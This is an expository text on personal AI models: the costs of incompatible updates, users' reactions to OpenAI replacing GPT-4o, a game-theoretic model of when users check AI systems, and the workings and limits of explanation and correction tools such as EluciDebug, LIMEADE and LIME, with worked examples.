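They tested the effect with a game in which online workers inspected boxes for defects. An AI partner called Marvin judged whether each box was defective, and the worker could accept its answer or spend time working out the correct answer independently. Accepting a right answer earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and working independently earned nothing. The researchers generated the true answers at random, so workers couldn't get better at judging boxes and could only learn when Marvin was wrong, for instance on boxes that were both blue and square.

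Marvin, the AI system, was right 80% of the time for the first 75 boxes. For some workers, an update then raised its accuracy to 85%. After the compatible update, Marvin failed only on a subset of the boxes it used to get wrong. If it had failed on blue square boxes, for example, it now failed only on small blue square ones. After the incompatible update, it failed on some boxes it used to get right. Workers who received the compatible update earned more than those who kept the old Marvin, while workers who received the incompatible update earned less, even though Marvin had become more accurate. The performance of workers in the incompatible group dropped at the update, then stabilised as they learned the new pattern of errors.

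Under the same payments, the mail sorter's update could be expensive for the user. With perfect knowledge of the old sorter, she would earn 80 × 4 cents, or $3.20, per hundred messages. Just after the update she would earn 70 × 4 − 10 × 16 cents, or $1.20, and once she had learned the new pattern she would earn $3.40. She loses $2 per hundred messages while relearning and gains 20 cents per hundred afterwards, so recovering the loss takes ten times as long as relearning did. If another update arrives before then, she is worse off than if the sorter had never improved. With a smaller penalty for wrong answers, she would recover sooner.

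Incompatible updates are also common in practice. The researchers trained classifiers to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000, and compared the two versions. The larger training set always improved performance, but compatibility scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. Adding the penalty raised compatibility with little loss of accuracy up to a point, after which further gains reduced accuracy much more. A personal model in its first weeks is similar because it also starts with few examples and quickly acquires more.

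A personal model may update daily, in small steps that each look harmless, but the losses can add up. If every update broke 2% of the cases that still worked, and none of those cases recovered, only 67% of the original cases would still work after 20 updates. A developer should therefore also compare the current model with the version on which the user formed her habits. A personal model also differs from a shared one in having only one user. Bansal and colleagues define a stricter kind of compatibility for an individual, in which an update must not break any case where that person relies on the model and it is right. They expect this to be difficult when many people share a system, because the developer would have to track what each of them believes. A personal assistant already has a record of which suggestions its user accepts without changes, and this could roughly indicate where she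 relies on it. New errors would matter much less on outputs that she always reviews.

### Replacing the model behind ChatGPT

OpenAI changed the default model in ChatGPT from GPT-4o to GPT-5 in August 2025. Users objected so strongly that the company temporarily restored GPT-4o for paying users, according to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026). In early 2026 OpenAI announced that it would withdraw developers' access to GPT-4o in February, and users protested under the hashtag #keep4o.

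Some of them complained of the loss that Bansal and colleagues describe. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analyses users' posts and finds people who had put a lot of effort into adapting GPT-4o to their work and regarded it as a dependable collaborator. One called losing it without notice "a huge blow to business". *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) collects English and Japanese comments from just after the switch. One user wrote that performance "feels uneven", better than the old version on some tasks but behind competitors on others. An update that fixed many errors but introduced many new ones would feel like this, even if it were better on average.

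Other users grieved for GPT-4o, describing it as a friend or companion and calling its successors cold. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* suggests that research on attachment to AI companions could explain the protest as a grief reaction rather than a rational assessment of lost capability. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) finds that people valued things that had developed through long use, but also judged whether the replacement was adequate and whether OpenAI had handled the decision reasonably. It concludes that a technically newer version is not automatically an effective replacement for the people using it.

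The posts come from people who cared enough to write, so they cannot show how common either reaction was. They also don't show whether users relied on GPT-5 where they shouldn't have. A study of that would need to record which tasks people delegated to the old model and count the errors they missed when they delegated the same tasks to the new one. Still, many users asked to be able to choose the earlier model, which would help with the problem of incompatible updates. With both available, a user could try them on her own work before changing her habits.

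### Trusting or checking

Checking is the obvious protection against an update that introduces new errors, but it takes time, and the point of trusting a system is to do less of it. Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Check?*, build a mathematical model around this trade-off. They define trust as reduced monitoring: a user trusts an AI system to the extent that she checks it less often. Their model is a repeated game between users and developers. A developer offers either a safe system, which costs extra to build, or an unsafe one, which risks a penalty. A user chooses one of five strategies:

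- always use the system and never check it;
- never use it;
- check every time, and stop using it if it proves unsafe;
- check every time until it has been safe for three rounds in a row, then check only a quarter of the time;
- check every time until it has been unsafe for three rounds in a row, then stay away and check only a quarter of the time.

The payoffs show why checking matters. The table lists them per round for a ten-round game, using the paper's standard values and a low checking cost of 0.1. A safe system is worth 4 to the user, and an unsafe one slightly harms her. The developer earns 4 from each use, pays 0.5 to make the system safe, and faces a penalty of only 0.1 if it is unsafe.

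| User's strategy | User, safe system | User, unsafe system | Developer, safe system | Developer, unsafe system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always use, never check | 4.00 | −0.80 | 3.50 | 3.90 |
| Never use | 0 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |
| Check every time | 3.90 | −0.18 | 3.50 | 0.39 |
| Check less after three safe rounds | 3.95 | −0.18 | 3.50 | 0.39 |
| Check less after three unsafe rounds | 3.90 | −0.13 | 3.50 | 0.39 |

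An unsafe system earns its developer 3.90 if users never check it, compared with 3.50 for a safe one. If users do check, they leave after one round and the developer earns only 0.39. If nobody refuses the system outright, an unsafe system earns more than a safe one only when more than about 89% of users never check, so a fairly small minority of vigilant users protects everyone. But as long as systems are safe, users who never check do slightly better than those who do. Others copy them, and the minority shrinks until it is too small to deter developers from building unsafe systems.

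Bashir and colleagues have individuals in both populations copy strategies that do well. They find three stable outcomes: unsafe systems that nobody uses, unsafe systems that everybody uses, and safe systems that everybody uses. Widespread use of unsafe systems can persist if they still give users some benefit and the penalty is smaller than the cost of safety. Universal use of safe systems is stable if the penalty exceeds that cost. With the weak penalty in the table, the result depended on the cost of checking. When this cost was low, developers converged on safety. At 0.5, safety and vigilance rose and fell in cycles. At 1, users stopped checking, developers switched to unsafe systems, and users then abandoned them. In a separate simulation where users and developers learned by trial and error, some users kept checking at higher costs, and safe development did not collapse completely until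 the cost reached 2. They conclude that penalties must be meaningful and the cost of checking must stay low enough for users to bear.

The model contains no data from real users, and it makes checking easier than it usually is by assuming that one check always reveals whether a system is safe and that a developer's system is either always safe or always unsafe. A personal model is more likely to be right most of the time, and the places where it is wrong can change. Other people's vigilance also protects its user less. Other people can expose a developer who cuts corners for everybody, but they cannot see that one user's message sorter has started burying messages from her son's school.

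Checking less after a run of good results is close to what a sensible person would do, but it makes new errors slower to catch when the model changes, as the mail sorter's update shows. After the update, ten of the 80 rankings that she accepts are wrong, or one in eight. If she checks a quarter of them and never discovers errors in the rest, she will accept about 32 rankings on average before she catches the first mistake, and by then she will have missed about three others. If she went back to checking every ranking after an update, she would catch the first mistake after about eight. She can do this only if the sorter displays a notice that it has changed.

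## Explaining a personal model so that its user can correct it

The user of a personal model can sometimes change it herself, whereas GPT-4o's users could only protest when OpenAI replaced it. If a mail sorter shows her that it put a message first because the message contained the word "urgent", she can correct the reason as well as the ranking, and one correction may fix many messages at once. Todd Kulesza, Simone Stumpf, Margaret Burnett and others on the team behind AutoCoder call this debugging, and they went on to study what people need to understand about a model to do it well.

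### Teaching people how a recommender works

In *Tell Me More?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012) gave 62 people an internet radio called AuPair to use for five days. Users started a station by naming an artist, and AuPair played songs by similar artists. They could steer the station by rating a song, complaining that it was too mellow, or adding a guideline, such as preferring garage rock or never playing anything from the 1980s. The researchers asked participants to listen for at least two hours and create at least three stations.

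All participants had a 15-minute lesson on the controls, and thirty also had 15 minutes on how the recommender worked. Those thirty learned that it compared artists by the words people use to describe them, where those words came from (such as music charts and Facebook pages), and which features it could extract from an audio file. Someone who knows this can steer a station better, for example by choosing a distinctive word like "Merseybeat" over a common one like "oldies".

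The researchers tested understanding with six multiple-choice questions about which action would best achieve a goal, such as hearing more artists similar to the Beatles. People who had taken the extra lesson scored higher on both the first and fifth days. Five days of use didn't significantly improve either group's score. But among people without the lesson, confidence that they understood AuPair rose from 4.5 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale, matching that of the people who had taken it. People who use a model for months may likewise become more confident that they understand it without understanding it better.

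Understanding was only weakly related to satisfaction. Neither the lesson nor participants' final scores predicted their satisfaction with their playlists. Participants whose scores improved most over the five days thought the effort of adjusting AuPair more worthwhile (p = 0.041) and tended to be more satisfied (p = 0.053). The link with satisfaction narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance, although the paper's abstract describes it as significant, and improvement accounts for only about 6% of the variation in satisfaction. The researchers also tested several relationships, so one or two results near 0.05 could easily be due to chance.

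Among people who had taken the lesson, those who adjusted and inspected AuPair more also improved more (r = 0.39). Among the others there was no relationship (r = 0.01). Kulesza and colleagues infer that better understanding led people to adjust the recommender more. It seems just as plausible that adjusting it led to better understanding. Someone who knows which features AuPair uses can learn from what it plays after each adjustment, while someone who doesn't would learn little from hearing another song. If so, people can learn about a model by correcting it, but only if they already know roughly how it works.

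### Soundness and completeness

Most software comes without a tutor, so users have to learn how it works from written explanations. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, studied two aspects of an explanation's fidelity. Soundness is the extent to which each part of the explanation is true of the model. Completeness is how much of the model the explanation covers. An explanation that lists only the top ten of a model's 10,000 features can be sound but is incomplete. An explanation that presents a complicated model as a simple rule is unsound.

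Their music recommender worked in two stages. From about 200,000 users of the music site Last.fm, it found the 15 whose tastes were closest to the participant's and picked 20 artists they often played. Then 100 decision trees, each a branching series of tests on features such as tempo and loudness, voted on which of those artists' songs the participant would like. Seventeen participants listened to up to eight recommended songs each. They had printed explanations to consult, and after each song a researcher asked why they thought the recommender had chosen it. The explanations came in four versions:

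| Version | Reasons for choosing a song | Similar listeners shown | Other information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and complete | Several of the real trees | 15 | Certainty, flow chart of the whole process |
| Medium on both | One tree fitted to imitate the 100 | 10 | Certainty |
| Sound but incomplete | Several of the real trees | 5 | None |
| Complete but unsound | A one-feature tree fitted to imitate the 100 | 15 | Certainty, flow chart of the whole process |

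Most people who used the medium version had among the poorest mental models, although the researchers had expected it to be the best compromise. Readers of the sound and complete version had three of the four best scores, and only they correctly described how the recommender chose songs. Soundness without completeness worked badly. People who saw the real trees pored over them, often neglected the flow chart if they had one, and expressed more than twice as much uncertainty as the others. Completeness seemed to help more, as people with either complete version named fewer features that the recommender didn't use, 4.6 on average against 6.3.

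With four or five people per version, these differences are only suggestive. The scores also counted correct statements minus incorrect ones, so people given fuller explanations had more correct material to repeat. People with better mental models were, if anything, slightly less satisfied with the songs.

The researchers measured trust in the explanations, not in the recommender, by adding together participants' ratings of how accurate and how complete they thought their explanations were. The complete but unsound version received the three lowest totals, and one of its readers couldn't understand why it kept returning to loudness. The sound and complete version received the most trust.

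These readers were right to be suspicious, unlike the students who believed made-up reasons for the labels on interview transcripts. But they may have noticed only that the explanation was implausible, not that it was false, since anyone who likes music knows that loudness alone doesn't decide what they enjoy. If the surrogate's reasons had been varied and sensible-sounding, the readers might have believed them. They also wrongly judged the explanation incomplete, so they didn't identify what was wrong with it.

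Whichever version they had, every participant at some point thought the recommender had information it lacked, such as the tone of the singer's voice, even though one of the sheets listed everything it could use. A user who makes this mistake could spend a long time trying to correct something that isn't in the model.

### EluciDebug, a classifier its user can edit

Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, built EluciDebug, a text classifier that users can correct by editing its explanations. It looks like an email program and sorts messages into two folders. For each message, it shows which words counted towards which folder and how the sizes of the folders affected the result. A separate panel lists every word the classifier uses, with a bar for each folder. The user can add words, remove them, or drag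 a bar up or down.

The classifier is a form of naive Bayes and multiplies probabilities in the same way as AutoCoder, but it counts how often each word occurs instead of recording only whether it is present. It estimates the probability of a word in a folder as

P(word | folder) = (p + F) / (Σp + ΣF)

A word that occurs twice in the message counts twice in the folder's product, which also includes the folder's share of the training messages. *F* is the number of times the word occurs in that folder's training messages, and *p* is a number of imaginary extra occurrences, usually 1, added so that a word that has never appeared in a folder doesn't reduce the product to zero. The sums run over all the words on the list.

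Suppose the folders are hockey and baseball, with equal numbers of training messages. The list has ten words, which together occur 30 times in each folder, so both denominators are 10 + 30 = 40. "Goalie" occurs once in hockey and never in baseball, while "player" occurs once in hockey and seven times in baseball. A new message contains "goalie" and "player" once each. The classifier gives it only a 33% chance of being about hockey, because "player" favours baseball more strongly than "goalie" favours hockey. The user sees this and drags the hockey bar for "goalie" upwards, which raises *p* for that word from 1 to 11.

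| | Hockey before the edit | Hockey after the edit | Baseball |
|---|---|---|---|
| "goalie" | 2/40 | 12/50 | 1/40 |
| "player" | 2/40 | 2/50 | 8/40 |
| Product | 0.0025 | 0.0096 | 0.0050 |

The chance of hockey rises to 66%, and the message moves to a different folder. If the user labels more messages, the real counts will grow and would gradually outweigh the ten imaginary occurrences of "goalie" she added. EluciDebug therefore increases *p* along with *F*, so that her edit keeps its influence. After each change, arrows show which predictions have become more or less certain, and a grey background marks messages that have just switched folders. She can undo as many edits as she likes.

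In the experiment, 77 people with little or no programming experience had 30 minutes to make the classifier as accurate as possible at separating messages about hockey from messages about baseball. The classifier started with ten labelled messages and 1,185 unlabelled ones. Forty participants used EluciDebug, and 37 used a version without explanations, in which they could only label messages. The table gives averages. F1 measures accuracy by combining the share of messages put in a folder that belong there with the share of messages belonging there that the classifier finds. A perfect classifier scores 1.

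| | EluciDebug | Labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled | 47 | 182 |
| Words added, removed and adjusted | 34.5, 8.2 and 18.3 | None |
| F1 of the classifier they worked with | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| F1 when retrained on every word in the labelled messages | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Mental-model score, out of 24 | 15.8 | 10.4 |

Each action in EluciDebug improved the classifier about twice as much as an action in the version that only allowed labelling. But EluciDebug's advantage depended on the classifier starting with only ten words, a limit set partly to keep the explanation readable. When the researchers retrained the classifiers on all the words in each participant's labelled messages, the people who had only labelled had better classifiers, because they had supplied almost four times as many examples. So editing is most useful when examples are scarce. This suits a personal model in its first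 weeks, since few people would label 182 messages to set up a mail sorter.

The mental-model test shows that people can use EluciDebug's kind of explanation, but not how much they would understand without it. Participants had to explain why a classifier trained on three short messages would put each of twelve others in a particular folder. Those who had used EluciDebug could see a list of the important words during the test, and the others couldn't. Most of their advantage came from spotting words with no obvious connection to the topic, which the list showed them. Both groups did badly on questions about folder size, averaging 1.8 and 0.6 out of 8, although EluciDebug displayed the effect of folder size with every prediction.

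The paper reports no measure of trust. EluciDebug's users rated it as more helpful, and one "felt in control of all the settings".

### LIMEADE, which turns advice into training examples

Dragging a bar works in EluciDebug because the bars represent numbers that the classifier uses. A neural network usually has no single number for "goalie". Lee, Downey and colleagues (2020), in *LIMEADE*, present a way to correct such a model using the vocabulary of its explanations. It requires only that someone can retrain the model on new examples. For a recommender of research papers, it works like this:

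1. The recommender suggests a paper and lists terms that explain the choice, such as "Turing" and "agents". The terms come from a simple surrogate, since the model itself uses other features.
2. The user marks "agents" as something she wants more of.
3. LIMEADE finds or creates examples that contain "agents" and labels them all as papers she likes. It gives more weight to examples that resemble the paper she was looking at.
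4. It adds these to her earlier ratings and retrains the model.

The weighting matters because advice may apply only in some contexts. Someone who wants more papers about the BERT language model doesn't want papers about the BERT gene.

Lee and colleagues tested the method on 20 image classifiers, each meant to recognise one kind of object. The classifiers began with two labelled images and were right 66.8% of the time on average. Two more labelled images raised this by 8.2 percentage points, while advice about which parts of two images mattered raised it by 9.3. A program simulated this advice, using outlines that people had already drawn around the objects. Advice helped more than labels for 16 of the 20 objects, though the difference was statistically significant for only seven. The largest gap was for motorcycles, where advice added 16.0 points and labels added 9.4. When the classifiers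 began with ten images, advice made no significant difference.

The user study used Semantic Sanity, a public website that recommends computer science papers. Twenty-one participants each built a feed on a topic of their choice, spending up to ten minutes with each of two versions. In one, they could only rate papers. The other also showed four explanatory terms per paper, with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. All 21 said the version with terms gave them more control, 17 trusted it more, and 18 were more confident that it wasn't missing relevant papers.

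Participants then rated recommendations from both feeds without knowing which feed each came from. The ratings did not differ significantly, and the averages slightly favoured the feed without terms. Participants' trust therefore rose without a detectable improvement in the recommendations. However, the study was small enough to miss a modest improvement, and ratings of recommended papers can't show which good papers a feed left out. A separate simulation with data from 30 feeds on the public site found a small benefit from advice, mostly for users who had rated very few papers.

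The version that people preferred added explanations and correction together, so the study cannot separate their effects on trust. People who trusted it more had marked 5.4 more terms on average than those who preferred the plain version, but that second group had only four people. One participant said the explanations would have been "really really annoying" without the correction buttons. This fits Bunt and colleagues' finding that people seldom think explanations of everyday software are worth opening. Explanations may become worth reading once users can act on them.

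Making explanations useful for correction can also make them less faithful, which Lee and colleagues call the explanation-action tradeoff. A user needs to see the model's main reasons to judge it, even if she has seen them before, but she needs something new to react to if she wants to improve it. If she gives "fairness" a thumbs-up, for example, papers about fairness rise in her feed, and "fairness" becomes the main reason for recommending most of them. An explanation that always listed the most influential terms would soon give her nothing new to correct, so Semantic Sanity also shows some less influential terms, chosen partly at random.

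### Correcting a model as a way of assessing it

A user can test an explanation by correcting it. If the explanation is true, changing a reason should change certain predictions. The students who believed the made-up reasons for transcript labels would have discovered the deception, which closer reading would not have revealed, as soon as they tried to correct a reason, because there was no program to respond.

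But a successful correction shows only that the explanation describes the model, not that the model is right. EluciDebug would respond just as precisely if its user dragged up the bar that sets how strongly "goalie" suggests baseball. Users may mistake this responsiveness for competence. The Semantic Sanity study is consistent with this, since every participant felt more in control and most felt more trust, but the recommendations were no better.

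When a correction doesn't change a prediction, it is also hard for the user to tell why. Stumpf's *Making Human-Centred Machine Intelligence Intelligible* gives an example from an earlier email classifier, in which a user has changed the weight of the word "please" but the program still files the message under "Resumes". The change may have worked as it should but been outweighed by other words. The developers had also tried an algorithm that combined the user's weight with the classifier's own. In pilot runs, it could frustrate people because it seemed "to disobey the user's change". But if the user was wrong about the word, balancing her opinion against the evidence could have made the classifier more accurate.

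Experiments suggest that correcting a model doesn't reliably make people think better of it. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020), giving feedback to a simulated system that detected objects in images lowered people's trust in it and made them think it less accurate, even when it had improved in response. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Ragan, 2026) reports the same effect in tasks with an objectively correct answer. Perhaps looking for things to correct makes errors more memorable than improvements.

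In Semantic Sanity, trust rose without a detectable improvement, whereas in these experiments it fell despite an improvement. The task may explain the difference, because only participants can say which papers they want, while whether an image contains an object is a matter of fact. A personal assistant handles both kinds of task, since it learns which meetings its user likes but can also get a deadline wrong. The experiments tested feedback in general, but someone who has corrected a stated reason at least knows what change to look for. To find out whether this helps, researchers could give people two classifiers that respond equally well to edits but differ in accuracy, then ask them to predict which new messages each will misfile.

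### When an edit makes the model worse

In their EluciDebug paper, Kulesza and colleagues warn that users' feedback can make a classifier's predictions worse. They cite two earlier studies, including the one in which Kulesza and colleagues introduced AutoCoder. Users may also not know what to change. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2011), in *Why-oriented end-user debugging of naive Bayes text classification*, found that people struggled to identify which words to adjust in another naive Bayes classifier.

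Even a sensible edit can make some predictions worse. In the hockey example, raising the weight of "goalie" increased the hockey denominator from 40 to 50, which made every other word on the list weaker evidence for hockey. Suppose "coach" has occurred eight times in hockey and seven times in baseball. Before the edit, a message whose only listed word is "coach" has a 53% chance of being about hockey (9/40 against 8/40). After the edit, the chance is 47% (9/50 against 8/40), so the model assigns the message to baseball. A user who checks only messages containing "goalie" will miss this change and conclude that her correction worked.

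Corrections can also be too strong. Four participants in the Semantic Sanity study complained that marking a term affected their feed too much, and the developers later reduced the effect. For scissors in the image experiment, by contrast, advice improved the classifier by 4.9 points on average, compared with 6.5 for extra labels.

EluciDebug's undo button lets users reverse harmful edits, but only if they notice the harm. The grey backgrounds help them notice, as does a running count of how many messages in each folder the classifier gets right. In ordinary use, this count could include only messages the user has labelled herself, and people who could edit words labelled about a quarter as many messages as people who couldn't.

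## LIME, a method for explaining single predictions of any model

Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) in "Why Should I Trust You?". LIME fits a simple surrogate to the model's behaviour on inputs similar to the one being explained. It can explain a neural network's predictions even though the network, unlike EluciDebug, usually has no separate number for each word.

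### How LIME builds an explanation

Suppose a mail sorter has put a message at the top of the inbox and its user wants to know why. LIME works as follows:

1. Describe the message with features that a person can understand, such as whether each word is present. The sorter itself may use quite different features.
2. Make many altered copies of the message by deleting words at random.
3. Run the sorter on every copy and record the scores.
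4. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the more the copy resembles the original.
5. Fit a simple model to the scores, treating errors on heavily weighted copies as more serious.

For images, the features are patches of similar neighbouring pixels, and LIME removes a patch by turning it grey.

The weight of a copy *z* of the original message *x* is

π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

where *D* is the distance between them. The kernel width σ sets how quickly the weight falls as a copy becomes less like the original. The explanation is the simple model *g* that minimises

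L(f, g, π) + Ω(g),  where L = Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

Here *f* is the sorter, and the sum runs over all the copies. *L*, the local infidelity, measures how badly *g* imitates the sorter on messages like this one, and Ω measures the complexity of *g*. If we minimized only *L*, the best imitation might use every word in the message, and few people would read it.

In their experiments, Ribeiro and colleagues used linear models for *g*, so each word adds to the score or subtracts from it. They set Ω to zero for up to *K* words and to infinity for more, which makes *K* a strict limit. Because comparing every possible set of *K* words would take too long, LIME chooses the words with Lasso, a form of regression that sets most weights to exactly zero, and then refits the weights of the chosen words by least squares.

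The textbook chapter *LIME* applies the method to a classifier that detects spam among YouTube comments. The classifier gives "For Christmas Song visit my channel! ;)" a 99% probability of being spam. In the examples shown, copies of the comment with some words removed still score 99% if they keep "channel!" and score 17% if they don't. LIME therefore gives all the weight to "channel!" and none to "visit" or the winking face.

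### A worked example

Suppose the message at the top of the inbox comes from someone the user knows and contains the word "invoice". To keep the arithmetic short, assume these are its only two features. Keeping or removing each one gives four versions of the message, and the sorter scores each version. Suppose also that a version's weight halves with each feature removed, as the formula gives if *D*² is the number of features removed and σ is about 1.2.

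| Known sender | "invoice" | Sorter's score | Weight | Score from LIME's linear model | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.90 | 1 | 0.88 | +0.02 |
| No | Yes | 0.40 | 1/2 | 0.44 | −0.04 |
| Yes | No | 0.80 | 1/2 | 0.84 | −0.04 |
| No | No | 0.48 | 1/4 | 0.40 | +0.08 |

Weighted least squares gives the linear model

g = 0.40 + 0.44 × (known sender) + 0.04 × ("invoice")

The weight for "invoice" is a weighted average of two effects. The word raises the sorter's score by 0.10 (from 0.80 to 0.90) when the user knows the sender and lowers it by 0.08 (from 0.48 to 0.40) when she doesn't. The versions with a known sender are closer to the original message and count twice as much, so the weight is (2 × 0.10 − 0.08) / 3 = 0.04. In the same way, the weight for the sender is (2 × 0.50 + 0.32) / 3 = 0.44. The error is largest for the version with neither feature, which counts least.

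The user would take this to mean that the message came first mainly because she knows the sender, and that "invoice" helped a little. This is a fair summary of why the sorter ranked the message highly, but it would mislead her about invoices from strangers. The sorter scores those lower than other mail from strangers, perhaps because many are scams. A linear explanation cannot show this because it gives each word only one weight.

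Ribeiro and colleagues encountered the same problem with a neural network that classified the sentence "This is not bad" as positive. LIME gave positive weights to both "not" and "bad", although only the two words together made the sentence positive. Someone who saw this explanation could easily think the network treats "bad" as positive on its own.

LIME can report how well the linear model fits the copies, and Ribeiro and colleagues suggest showing this to users, which would help when the fit is poor. In the mail example, however, the linear model accounts for 96% of the weighted variation in the sorter's scores, so a user who saw that figure would have no reason to suspect that the linear model is wrong about strangers' invoices.

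Ribeiro and colleagues also tested LIME on classifiers of book and DVD reviews when they knew which words each prediction used. They had trained these classifiers to use no more than ten words for any one review. On average, LIME found more than 90% of those words. This is good evidence that the method works when a short linear explanation is possible, but weaker evidence that it works on neural networks, because these classifiers were chosen to be simple.

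They then simulated a user who distrusts a random quarter of all the words. She rejects a prediction if, according to LIME's linear model, it would change without those words. The researchers compared her decisions with whether the prediction actually changed when they removed the words. With LIME, her F1 score for picking out trustworthy predictions was between 0.92 and 0.97. It was 0.82 to 0.94 with a method based on the model's gradients, and 0.45 to 0.58 with a simpler method that deletes the most influential words until the prediction changes. But the simulated user knows exactly which words to distrust and makes no arithmetic mistakes, so the result shows that LIME's explanations contain the information needed to judge a prediction, not that people would use it.

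### How far the explanation depends on its settings

The kernel width can change an explanation considerably. In the mail example, halving σ to 0.6 raises the weight for "invoice" from 0.04 to 0.09, and doubling it to 2.4 lowers the weight to 0.02. The weight for the sender changes proportionally less, from 0.49 with the narrow kernel to 0.42 with the wide one. If the sorter had given 0.55 instead of 0.48 to the version with neither feature, "invoice" would count in the message's favour with the narrow kernel (+0.09) and slightly against it with the wide one (−0.01).

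There is no generally accepted way to choose the width. For data in tables, LIME's Python software sets it to 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns. The textbook chapter questions where the 0.75 comes from and recommends trying several widths to see whether the explanations make sense. This is risky because people who keep the explanation that looks most sensible will tend to confirm what they already believed about the model. More recently, *Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations* (2024) finds no widely accepted criterion for real data, and *Green LIME* (2025) describes the choice as still under discussion.

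A narrow kernel makes the explanation more faithful to the model, since a straight line fits a small stretch of a curve better than a large one. But it also gives most copies almost no weight, so the explanation rests on few of them and varies more between runs. *OptiLIME* (2020) confirmed this trade-off by running LIME at different widths. *Locally Invariant Explanations* (2022) used an artificial classifier to show where the width matters most. Narrow and wide kernels gave stable explanations deep inside a class, but their explanations differed significantly close to the boundary between two classes. For a mail sorter, explanations are therefore least dependable for messages that only just count as important or only just miss, which are the ones the user most needs help with.

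Other explanation methods can disagree with LIME even when every method works correctly. The simplest alternative is to remove one feature at a time from the original message and record how far the score falls. SHAP, another popular model-agnostic method, adds the features one by one in every possible order and averages the change that each feature makes. For the message about an invoice, they give these results:

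| Method | Known sender | "invoice" |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one feature at a time | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| LIME, with the weights above | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| SHAP | 0.41 | 0.01 |

All three methods rank the sender first, but their weights for "invoice" differ tenfold. Removing one feature at a time shows what would happen if only that feature were missing. SHAP shows a feature's average effect, including its effect in messages that lack the other feature. In this example, LIME approaches the first row as its kernel narrows, and matches the last row if all four versions count equally. So the methods differ mostly in how much they reflect messages unlike the one on the screen, and a user who sees only a list of weights cannot tell which choice the designer made.

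Some explanation methods disagree with LIME by design. *Locally Invariant Explanations* presents LINEX, a method that gives less weight than LIME does to a feature whose effect changes rapidly nearby. This makes its explanations more stable near a boundary, but it can also understate a feature that decided the outcome.

### Explanations that change between runs

With two features, LIME can try all four versions of a message, so repeated runs give the same result. A message with thirty different words has about a billion versions. LIME can try only a few thousand of them, chosen at random, so two runs may explain the same prediction differently.

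In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) measured how much LIME's explanations vary between runs. They trained a classifier to tell malignant tumours from benign ones using 30 measurements, then ran LIME 100 times on one case. Each run used 1,000 altered copies of the case and listed the five most important measurements. Only three measurements appeared consistently, and their order changed between runs.

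The explanations varied more for a neural network that predicted sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, from 25 measurements taken at 24 points in time. Zhou and colleagues compared the lists of features from 20 runs of LIME by dividing the number of features two lists shared by the number that appeared in either. Two lists of five features with two in common score 2/8, or 0.25. The average score was 0.26 for one patient and 0.18 for another, so most of the reasons a doctor saw would have changed if she had run LIME again.

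Their remedy, S-LIME, draws more copies when the evidence is weak. Before adding a feature to the list, it tests whether the same feature would probably beat its closest rival on a fresh set of copies. If the test gives a p-value of *p* and the designer requires α, S-LIME increases the number of copies from *n* to about

n × (Z_α / Z_p)²

where *Z* is the value of a standard normal distribution that corresponds to each probability. With 1,000 copies, a p-value of 0.20 and a requirement of 0.05, this is 1,000 × (1.64 / 0.84)², or about 3,800 copies. In the sepsis test, the overlap between lists of five rose to 1.00 for the first patient and 0.78 for the second, but S-LIME could use up to 100,000 copies. More copies also cannot correct a badly chosen kernel width, or make a linear explanation suit a model that isn't close to linear.

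Unstable explanations are a particular problem when a model is still learning. If LIME's explanation lists "school" on Monday and "deadline" on Tuesday for similar messages, the user may conclude that the sorter has learned something when LIME has only drawn different copies. She could also miss a real change because she is used to explanations that vary at random. A designer could reuse the same random choices every time, but this would only hide the uncertainty.

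Deleting words also produces text that nobody would write. One altered copy of the YouTube comment reads "Christmas Song visit my ;)". A model trained on whole sentences may respond strangely to such fragments, and the explanation will then reflect behaviour that the user never encounters. LIME's usual samples for tables have a similar fault, because they ignore how features depend on each other. For example, LIME might pair a school's sender address with a message sent at three in the morning. *Regional Explanations* (2026) identifies ignoring these dependencies as a source of inconsistent explanations.

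In *Trusting Machine Learning Models with LIME*, a Data Skeptic podcast interview, Ribeiro defended the use of unusual samples, arguing that an explainer limited to real examples would inherit their coincidences. If every message from a child's school contains the word "pupils" and comes from the same address, testing which of the two a mail sorter responds to requires copies that lack one of them. This is a good argument for separating features that normally occur together, though it doesn't require broken sentences. *LIME-LLM* (2026) has a language model write fluent replacements for parts of the text, and reports more stable and plausible explanations than random deletion gives. However, the language model might fill a gap with whatever usually occurs there and so restore the coincidence.

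These faults arise when everyone is acting in good faith, but a developer can also build a biased model so that explainers like LIME make it look harmless.

### Submodular pick, for judging the whole model

Ten explanations chosen at random may all contain the same reason. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore added submodular pick, which chooses a small set of predictions whose explanations cover as many important features as possible. The designer sets the size of this set by estimating how many explanations the user is likely to read.

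The procedure first runs LIME on every candidate message and records the size of each feature's weight, ignoring whether it is positive or negative. A feature's overall importance is the square root of the sum of these sizes. The procedure then chooses the message whose features have the greatest total importance, and after that repeatedly chooses whichever message adds the most importance from features not yet shown. For example, suppose there are three messages and the user will look at two:

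| | Known sender | "invoice" | "school" | "unsubscribe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message A | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0 | 0 |
| Message B | 0.36 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Message C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Overall importance | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

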